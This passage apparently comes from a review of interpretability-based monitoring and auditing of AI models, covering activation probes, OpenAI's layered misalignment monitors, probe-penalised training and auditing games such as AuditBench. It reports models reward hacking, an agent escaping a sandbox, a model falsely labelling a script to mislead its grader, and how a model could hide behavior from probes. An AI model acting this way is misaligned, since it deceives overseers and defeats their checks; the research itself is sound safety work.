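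Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result. With equal weights, a window with one token that scores 4 and nine that score −1 averages −0.5, while a window of ten malicious tokens that each score 4 averages 4. An older probe with a similar purpose keeps a moving average that gives half the weight to the newest token's score and half to everything before it. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically searches for better programs, to invent more designs.

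### What the Gemini probes caught and missed

For the long-prompt tests, the researchers surrounded short requests with whole code repositories, up to about a million tokens. They trained only one of the probes, an attention probe, on long prompts. The last column is the weighted average error over all the tests, including several not shown here.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
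|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Ten-token window (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
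| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |

The averaged linear probe missed almost every long attack but only about one short attack in seven. According to the paper, the ordinary attention probe's weakness on long inputs is that it raises too many alarms. In the paper's results, however, it raised no false alarms on these inputs and missed 88% of attacks, as the dilution argument predicts.

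Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it used 22 times the computing resources because the activations no longer fit in the processors' fast memory. Choosing a better pooling method reduced error far more than choosing the best random starting values. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starts, and picking the best start typically lowered the weighted error by about 0.3 percentage points. Switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design lowered it from 6.4% to 2.5%.

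The selected probe missed 8.58% of short attacks and 26% of those spread over several messages, where Flash missed 14%. Its weighted error is only 2.64% because the formula gives most of the weight to harmless traffic, which the probe rarely flagged. Flash and Pro both have lower errors in the table, although the paper claims in places that its probes outperform the language models. Given the large uncertainty, the data supports at most the claim that the probes and language models perform comparably.

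The difference in compute is much clearer. Kramár and colleagues estimate that the selected probe needs less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model monitor. A linear probe on a model of width 4,096 needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while one pass through a separate model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion. The Gemini probes contain small networks, so their advantage is smaller than in this example but still very large. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

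Monitors of every kind can be evaded, and Kramár and colleagues report that theirs do little against attackers who adapt to them.

### Asking the question before reading the answer

The probes above read activations that the model produced for another purpose. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI also tested a method they call prompted probing. The software inserts the conversation into a new prompt, adds a question about the property, such as whether the passage contains violence, and runs a probe on the activations at the end. The probe can draw on more information than the model's final "yes" or "no".

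They compared it with probes on raw activations and probes on SAE features, all in a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labeled passages, recognise wrong answers to factual questions, and classify film reviews as positive or negative. For the SAE probes, the software recorded each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, then kept the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. Keeping about 1,000 features worked best.

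Asking the model directly was a reasonable baseline, but probes did substantially better with enough labeled examples. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing where the extra computation is practical, because it needed fewer examples and generalized well. Where it is not, they found that SAE probes work better than probes on raw activations. Earlier comparisons gave mixed results, and some found little or no benefit from SAE features unless the software took each feature's highest activation across all tokens. Part of the advantage may therefore come from this pooling.

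Both improvements have drawbacks that the raw probe avoids. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE on 136 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on 7.7 billion more, which makes sense only if many probes will share the SAE. Goodfire's *rakuten sae probes for pii detection* describes SAE probes and raw activation probes built for Llama 3.1 8B to detect personal data. Goodfire froze the SAE while training the probes and ignored the decoder, since a monitor doesn't need to reconstruct the activation.

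Prompted probing requires another pass through the large model, so it loses most of the 10,000-fold saving. When a developer monitors several properties, putting the question after the conversation reduces the extra processing. If the question comes first, checking a 10,000-token conversation for five properties means processing more than 50,000 tokens. If it comes last, the model can process the conversation once and then only the five endings, which is about 10,150 tokens in total if each ending has 30.

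### A signal for cheating

Gemini's probes check for harmful requests from users. Developers also want to know what a model is doing during training, where a common problem is reward hacking. This means the model earns its reward through a shortcut, such as finding the answer key, instead of doing the task.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) across three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common tests for AI agents. These percentages cover a wide range of conduct, including recognising that it is being evaluated, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem itself. A model that remarks on being tested and then solves the task honestly is much less worrying than one that steals the answers, so the 96% is not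 a rate of serious misconduct.

To find a signal for this, the researchers took simple synthetic code examples and subtracted the average activation on honest ones from the average on cheating ones. Synthetic examples come with known labels, but they are simpler than real work, so the resulting direction might capture some accidental feature of them. To check, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated the direction most strongly. One was about computer makers designing machines to do well on a speed test instead of being fast, and another described an image-conversion program that hid information it would need later. Both passages involve gaming a measure and are very different from the code examples, which is good evidence that the direction represents something general.

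However, both passages describe cheating, and a model reading them is not cheating. The same direction might be active when an agent honestly reviews a report on reward hacking, causing a monitor to raise a false alarm. Goodfire says that its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. The company sells interpretability software, so independent tests of these claims would be valuable.

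Goodfire suggests pausing a run when a hack is in progress, or using the alarms to find broken environments and impossible tasks that encourage cheating. The second use needs less accuracy. If a probe flags 90% of attempts in one environment and 10% in another, the first environment probably has a problem, even if many individual alarms are wrong.

### One bad session in ten thousand

Individual alarms matter more when a monitor runs on real users' sessions. Suppose a probe flags 93% of bad sessions and 5.5% of harmless ones, and that 100 of a million sessions are bad. It would flag 93 bad sessions and about 55,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 590 would be genuine.

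The same probe would look excellent in training if half of a million rollouts involved cheating. It would catch 465,000 of the 500,000 cheating rollouts and raise 27,500 false alarms, so 94% of its alarms would be genuine. Whether a monitor is usable therefore depends on how common cheating is, as well as on the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates. For half of the alarms to be genuine in the rare case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.5% to about 0.009%. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts, which would still mean about 7,000 false alarms per million.

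Most developers deal with this by adding a slower, more accurate check. For example, a language model might review every session the probe flags, confirming 90% of the bad ones and wrongly confirming 1% of the harmless ones.

| Sessions remaining | Bad | Harmless | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the probe | 93 | 54,995 | 0.17% |
| After the reviewer | 84 | 550 | 13% |

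The reviewer reads about 5.5% of the traffic, and people have to look at a few hundred sessions, assuming the reviewer does as well on flagged sessions as on typical ones. But both stages may misclassify harmless sessions that resemble attacks, and if the reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless sessions the probe flags, 5,500 false alarms remain. The reviewer also can't recover the seven bad sessions that the probe missed, and the share caught falls from 93% to 84% after review.

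Kramár and colleagues tested a version that uses the language model even less. Their software accepts the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high and sends only the prompts in between to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts this way gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone. Another setting, paired with Flash, did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Beyond the best setting, sending more prompts increased the error, presumably because the language model's wrong answers were replacing correct decisions by the probe. The researchers chose these settings using the test results, and the error bars overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

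Published figures are easy to misread if they don't specify the stage of monitoring. The rates in the Gemini table are for each probe or language model working alone, so they measure how much work a first stage would pass on, not how often a person would be interrupted. Snowflake, a data-platform company, has published figures from a later stage. Its monitor reads records of what AI agents did rather than activations, but it faces the same base-rate problem. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* reports that a detailed review of 610 flagged internal sessions confirmed 21 as dangerous and 561 as authorized work, and left the rest unresolved. About 3% of the flagged sessions were therefore confirmed as dangerous, but these figures don't show how many dangerous sessions the monitor missed.

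### Four layers at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company uses probes as the first in a series of checks. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language summary, describes the stages. The probes detect worrying patterns in activations, and OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms. A language model then reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. If the case still looks serious, an investigating agent can read the whole history and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

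OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, so it also sends the second layer a random 5% of the sessions they don't flag. In the earlier example, this would add about 47,000 sessions to the 55,000 that the probe flagged, nearly doubling the reviewer's work. The sample would catch few of the seven missed sessions and is mainly useful for revealing larger blind spots. If the probes missed all 1,000 instances of some new behavior, the sample would contain about 50 of them.

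The summary also reports a test based on a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face servers. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running during that evaluation. When the company later replayed the recorded behavior, the current system alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, the monitors took 15 minutes to detect a model that had reached the internet from a training run, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

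The September case is stronger evidence than the replay, because the replay was OpenAI's own reconstruction of an incident it already understood. Both times are for the whole system, including the reviewer, so neither case establishes how accurate the probes are. A good reviewer could have produced the same result with mediocre probes.

### When a probe goes stale

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can run the same monitor on each one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks misalignment flags across the steps of reinforcement learning to spot new behaviors and regressions, and to help decide whether to continue or modify the training.

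Reading such a trend requires knowing whether the model or the monitor has changed. If a share q of rollouts are bad, and the monitor flags a share T of the bad ones and F of the harmless ones, the total it flags is

qT + (1 − q)F

If 1% of rollouts contain the bad behavior (q), and the probe flags 93% of those (T) and 5.5% of the rest (F), the monitor flags 6.4% of all rollouts. Suppose further training doubles q to 2% but lowers T to 50%, while F stays the same. The monitor still flags 6.4% of rollouts, so a developer watching only that rate would not notice the increase in bad behavior.

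Further training can make a probe inaccurate in two ways, which need different repairs. Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 1, and harmful texts average (2, 0) while harmless ones average (0, 0). If training adds (1.5, 0) to every activation, the averages become (3.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), and the probe flags nearly everything. It still ranks the texts correctly, so raising the threshold to 2.5 repairs it. If training instead rotates the harmful direction by 90 degrees, harmful texts average (0, 2) and score 0, the same as harmless ones, so the probe needs new weights. Smaller rotations reduce the gap between the two groups' average scores by less, with a 60-degree rotation halving it.

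A shift of the whole distribution is easy to notice because it also changes the scores on a fixed set of harmless texts. A rotation may leave those scores unchanged, so detecting it requires labeled harmful examples. The most direct check is to run the same labeled set through every checkpoint and recompute the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and AUROC, which measures ranking. The developer should use the same software version throughout.

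Training a fresh probe on the new checkpoint helps to show why the old probe performs poorly. If the old probe has an AUROC of 60% and the new one 95%, the information is still present but in a different direction. If both do badly, the probed layer may no longer represent the property linearly, or there may be too few labeled examples.

A fixed set of texts will become outdated. The recorded examples of cheating came from an earlier checkpoint, and a more capable model may cheat in ways they don't cover. The developer also needs to label some of the current model's rollouts, including a random sample of those the probe did not flag. If only one rollout in 10,000 is bad, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, so the developer will have to provoke the behavior to get enough examples.

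### Training against a probe

A developer who trusts a probe may also want to use its score in training. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a November 2026 experiment in which Goodfire did this. Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe to penalise the unwanted behavior. The company says the technique sharply reduces cheating, and in early tests it also reduced flattery. So far, Goodfire has tried it only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones.

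The danger is that the model keeps the behavior but represents it differently, as with the cat direction earlier. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is twice the probe's score.

| What the model learns | Reward for the answer | Probe score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat, with the same representation | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stop cheating | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheat, with a representation the probe misses | 1 | 0 | 1 |

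The highest total goes to the outcome the developer least wants, in which the problem remains but the warning disappears. Training won't necessarily find this solution, since honest work may be easier to learn, especially if honest answers can also earn the reward. The example shows only that a falling probe score is no longer evidence of better behavior once the score is part of the objective.

How the developer applies the penalty probably affects the risk. If the training software computes gradients through the activations, each step pushes them directly away from the probe's direction, whether or not the output changes. If the penalty only changes the reward for a finished attempt, as in reinforcement learning, the pressure on the activations is indirect, but it still favors any version of the model that happens to cheat with a lower probe score.

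The result of Goodfire's puzzle task is relatively easy to check because opening a file leaves a record that doesn't depend on the probe. Many other behaviors, including flattery, leave no such record. A developer can check those by keeping a second probe out of training, preferably one built from different examples and a different layer, and having people label a sample of the outputs. If the training probe's score falls while the other measures stay the same, the model has probably learned to lower that score without changing the behavior. The second probe is not fully independent, since a change that hides a representation from one probe may hide it from both.

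Developers can create a weaker form of the same pressure without adding a penalty. If they train 20 versions of a model and release the one with the fewest alarms, they favor both versions that behave well and versions whose bad behavior the probe misses. They can distinguish the two using labeled tests that played no part in choosing the version.

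## Do these tools help auditors find safety problems?

Before a developer releases a model, auditors look for unintended behavior, such as flattery, sabotage or a hidden goal. If they find nothing, the model may be sound or the audit may have missed something. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on models with known flaws. One team trains a flaw into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is investigate with different tools. The researchers then count how many auditors find it.

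### A model with a secret about chocolate

This kind of test, called an auditing game, comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in 2025. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers who made the target model invented an academic paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. It claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers first trained the target model on synthetic documents about the paper, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

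If an auditor asks the model for an omelette recipe and the recipe includes chocolate, the auditor has found a symptom. To win, the auditor must find the cause, which is that the model exploits what it believes are errors in its reward. Three of the four human teams found it.

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't replay the game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) replaced the humans with AI agents, which keep no memory of earlier attempts. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. Much of the gain could come from the extra attempts, since four independent attempts at 13% would include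 at least one win 43% of the time, although the pooling step still has to recognise the right answer.

Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded only with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the target, and failed with one trained without the documents about the fictional paper. The SAE may therefore have been an indirect way of searching for those documents. In a real audit, the relevant documents might be very rare, or the flaw might not come from any particular documents.

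Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public copy of the target model and its datasets in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so researchers outside Anthropic can now run the same auditing game.

### NLAs without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the game in May 2026 to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in English. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and the auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the original game. This time, they trained both the NLA and the SAE only on generic text.

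Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditing agents without training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show one of its quirks, read NLA explanations across the answer, and found that they described the quirk as a known reward-model bias.

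The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the target's training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional documents. Those agents often found the documents almost at once by searching for "reward model". The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the quirks. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found, so it helped by connecting them.

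Choosing which layer to read would be harder in a real audit than it was in this experiment. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual quirks but never reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer could easily have picked that later layer, where the researchers trained their other Claude NLAs.

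The NLA also started as a copy of the target, so its parameters contained knowledge of the fictional paper. Its explanations might have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation. The clue would help an auditor either way, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the NLA read the secret from the activations.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Testing tools on one model can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, including secret loyalty to Russian interests, making up citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained each behavior using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. This produced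 56 models, one for each combination.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of tool and target was run 16 times, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

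| Additional tool | Reads or changes activations? | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without a helper model | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
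| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all get the target to write something other than an ordinary reply. A model trained to keep a secret in its assistant replies may still reveal it when continuing a document or writing the user's lines. For example, the model that favored Anthropic researchers produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies. The helper model mattered because it wrote many varied prompts. Without it, agents didn't use text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

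The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that learned from example conversations and had the same milder training. The tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The SAE and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

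The SAE helped more with one behavior than the averages suggest. When a model was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with no extra tool and in 8 with the SAE, because features about AI governance suggested what to ask. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that don't use activations.

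### Why a good reading may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an agent does with it the tool-to-agent gap. On a model that cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers, the SAE gave a relevant clue: features for the format of competitive programming problems were active. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Honesty steering did more harm, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated these confessions instead of the real problem.

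The internal tools may also have been at a disadvantage because the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read activations from 50 generic prompts. If a behavior appears only when the model writes a reward function, its representation may be inactive on all 50. A stronger agent might also make better use of the same readings. *AuditBench* is therefore good evidence about how much these tools helped this agent, but much weaker evidence about what the activations contain. It also didn't test NLAs or model diffing.

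At least one result points the other way. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access (only to a model's inputs and outputs) was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### What the tools added in real audits

In a real audit, researchers don't know the correct answer in advance, so they need another way to confirm a reading. The clearest success involved a bug that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the NLA's explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

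In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left untranslated. They later found training data that matched this description. This confirmation doesn't depend on the NLA, and developers can fix the cause.

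NLAs also helped researchers interpret the case in which Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged tool and reported its own answer to a sum. An automated behavioral test had already found the problem. The NLA explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. SAE features supported the NLA's account of the sum, but they are less direct evidence about intent.

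In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's explanations described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. The macro and the false label were both visible in the script, so what the NLA added was a possible motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning about rewards by steering Opus 4.6 in the toy task with odd and even numbers, but that was a different model in a much simpler situation.

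In all three cases, the output already showed that something was wrong, and the tools helped explain the problem rather than find it.

### Looking for unspoken suspicion

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a better case for internal tools because the model may never mention it. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing to track how evaluation-aware behavior emerged during training, as described in the system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

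Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated NLA explanations for 50 random tokens in each Opus 4.6 transcript. They counted a transcript as evaluation-aware if any of the 50 explanations indicated that the model recognised a test. By this measure, Anthropic reports awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, even though the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

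Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more like real use lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

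The percentages are hard to interpret. With 50 explanations per transcript, an error rate of 0.1% per explanation would mean that about 5% of transcripts are flagged by mistake. The measure can also miss obvious cases. In a scenario where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model openly said it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. Even the explanations for tokens right next to those remarks did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. They plan to include it in future pre-release audits.

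Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test would take far less computing power. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie. Both concerns are reasonable, but the study did not compare the two methods.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs, which had by then attracted a large share of interpretability research, were useful for a practical task. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training, and the final test used jailbreaks that were not in the training examples. The researchers expected SAE features to do well on this test because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be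 less likely to learn accidental patterns.

A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature did worse. Probes that used five or more SAE features were close to perfect on familiar examples but generalized less well than the linear probe, although the researchers had predicted they would generalize better. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped, but the linear probe still did better.

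The SAEs helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, including whether they ended in brackets. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods without SAEs spotted such problems about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes several cases in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

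After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team decided to work less on SAEs and to explore model diffing, deliberately flawed models and models that reason in writing. It still considered SAEs useful for investigating mysterious behavior. In December 2025, Nanda, who leads the team, described a broader move away from trying to understand models completely and towards methods that researchers can test on safety-related tasks.

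The experiment on harmful requests is evidence against using SAEs for probing, but it is little evidence against reading activations, since the best-performing probe read them too. Results for SAE probes are also mixed, as Tillman and Mossing found that they beat raw activation probes on GPT-4o. Both they and the DeepMind team tried taking each feature's highest value across the text, so that method doesn't explain the disagreement.

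### What the tool-builders say in reply

Marks, who works on auditing at Anthropic, replied to the DeepMind team that the test was a poor match for what SAEs are supposed to do. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not make a better classifier than a probe trained on labeled examples. He also objected to counting the linear probe's result as a success for interpretability. If nobody examines the direction the probe learns, it is just a classifier, and its better performance suggests that interpretability in general is needed less often than people thought.

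A member of the DeepMind team answered that detecting harmful intent is an important task, so being outperformed on it still counts against SAEs. The decision was also based on several failed applications and on known defects such as missing features. The researcher argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them.

Marks thinks interpretability is most useful when researchers can't collect the right labeled data. For example, a model that gives whatever answer its user believes is correct behaves exactly like an honest model on every question where the user is right. If researchers can't tell which answers are right on harder questions, they can't build a dataset that separates the two models. Inspecting how a model arrives at its answers might reveal the difference.

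Marks's practical example is weaker than his argument. He and his colleagues used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without data that isolated gender. Another researcher later showed that deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. A convincing answer would require an important case where putting that effort into data fails and an internal tool succeeds.

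### Are planted flaws easier to find?

Planted flaws are probably easier for auditors to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them through a short, narrow round of training, which can leave readable traces like those Minder, Dumas and colleagues found. Natural flaws may develop gradually from varied data and leave no such traces.

Training a model on documents that describe its flaw gives auditors another advantage, because the model can repeat those descriptions. In *AuditBench*, text completion with a helper model found 86.6% of behaviors in document-trained models that had milder training against confession, and 82.6% in those that had stronger training. The method's gains were much smaller on models trained only on examples. A model that developed a tendency to flatter users naturally probably has no such document to repeat.

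Auditors in tests with planted flaws also know there is something to find. In a real audit, they have to decide when to stop looking, and they may dismiss a real clue because most models don't have a secret goal. But training a model not to confess a planted flaw could make that flaw harder to find than a natural one the model doesn't hide. The Russian answers, for instance, were easy to notice, although their cause was not. Success rates on planted flaws therefore can't be used to estimate how many natural flaws an audit would catch.

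### Held-out flaws, equal budgets and innocent models

A fairer test would hide some flaws from the tools' designers. In its July 2025 study, Anthropic used the chocolate model both to develop its agent and to test it, and acknowledges that this may have affected the results. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models covering 6 of the 14 behaviors, but their overall success rates cover all 56 models. Reporting the other 8 behaviors separately would show how much of the performance carries over to behaviors not used for tuning. Each tool was run 896 times, but on only 14 behaviors, so adding one more behavior could change the tools' ranking.

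Compute budgets for audits need to include work done outside the agent. *AuditBench* let each agent write the same number of tokens but didn't count the text from its tools. The limit therefore excluded the work a helper model did for the three best tools, as well as the large amount of compute used to train the SAE beforehand. A comparison could instead give each auditor the same total compute, and let an auditor that only questions the model use the NLA's share to ask more questions. The result would depend on how many audits the NLA's training compute is divided across.

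False alarms should count too, because an *AuditBench* agent can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty, but in a real audit somebody would have to investigate each one. Some correct guesses may also come from general knowledge of how models tend to misbehave. Running the same agents on the original Llama model and checking their guesses against the list of 14 behaviors would show how often this happens.

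In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two benign versions with no planted flaw. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a human researcher had two hours to judge all five models. He identified every model correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time, so the result is encouraging, but the test was small.

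The audit used only the models' behavior. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and some wrote openly about their hidden goal, but the automated auditor's overall reports and scores pointed to only one of the three. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The human auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A tool that adds thousands of readings of the models' internals could make this problem worse. Treutlein and colleagues could test this by repeating the game with saboteurs trained to hide their goal. One group of auditors would get the transcripts and another would get the transcripts plus NLA explanations, with the same two hours for each group.

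## Why might this tooling become shared infrastructure, and who would run it?

Before an auditor can read a model's activations, someone has to get hooks working on its architecture, collect activations, and often train and label a dictionary. Research groups, companies and auditors now do much of this work separately. A shared system would do it once and let others use the results. Four arguments favor such a system, but they differ in strength and don't all support the same kind of institution.

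### Paying again for every new model

Puri and colleagues call the work of interpreting each new model from scratch a "transparency tax", which grows as developers release models faster. Goodfire used about 480 GPU-hours to collect activations from one layer of Kimi K2. If 20 groups each collected the same activations, 9,120 of their 9,600 GPU-hours would be duplicated work.

Sharing these tools saves work only if several groups want to study the same layer of the same model. It saves much more for a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which takes a lot of compute to train, than for a Jacobian lens, which researchers can easily fit themselves.

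Some duplication is useful too. Neuronpedia lists sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Llama-3.1-8B from both EleutherAI and Fudan University's OpenMOSS team. The dictionary of concepts an SAE learns varies so much between training runs that one team's may contain concepts the other's missed. The case for sharing activations is therefore stronger than the case for sharing one official dictionary, because any number of groups can train different dictionaries on the same activations.

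Activations are awkward to share as files, though. Goodfire's 33 terabytes would take about three days to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Sending a small program to the machine that holds the data is easier, but somebody has to run that machine.

### Models too large for a university

Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, argues for a shared host, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). He argues that most academics cannot in practice use models with more than about 100 billion parameters, even when anyone can download them. At 2 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, which would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each and leave no room for activations. The researcher also has to make several machines work together, which takes much more engineering than running an experiment on one GPU.

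Hardware is less of a barrier now than it was then. Goodfire ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on eight GPUs. But those GPUs are still expensive, and a group that needs them for four hours a week would leave them idle 98% of the time. About 40 groups with that need could in principle share one machine.

Academics don't always need the largest models, since a probe trained on a small model can work on a much larger one. But other results depend on how strong the model is. For example, the NLA explanations gave Qwen3-8B information it couldn't work out from the text. Researchers who can study only small models could therefore overestimate what a tool would add to an audit of a large one.

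This argument supports a public computing service for open-weight models. It has little bearing on models whose developers keep the parameters private, including many that auditors most want to examine.

### Rerunning somebody else's finding

To check a claim about a model's activations, other researchers need the same model version, texts and software. They usually can't start without the model's parameters. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' steering experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 unless the company provides access.

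Tracing a behavior to its cause takes even more material. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its Olmo models with their training materials, describes how Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior (Ai2, 2026). Researchers can find a certain direction in a model from its final parameters alone, but they need the training data to find the examples that produced it.

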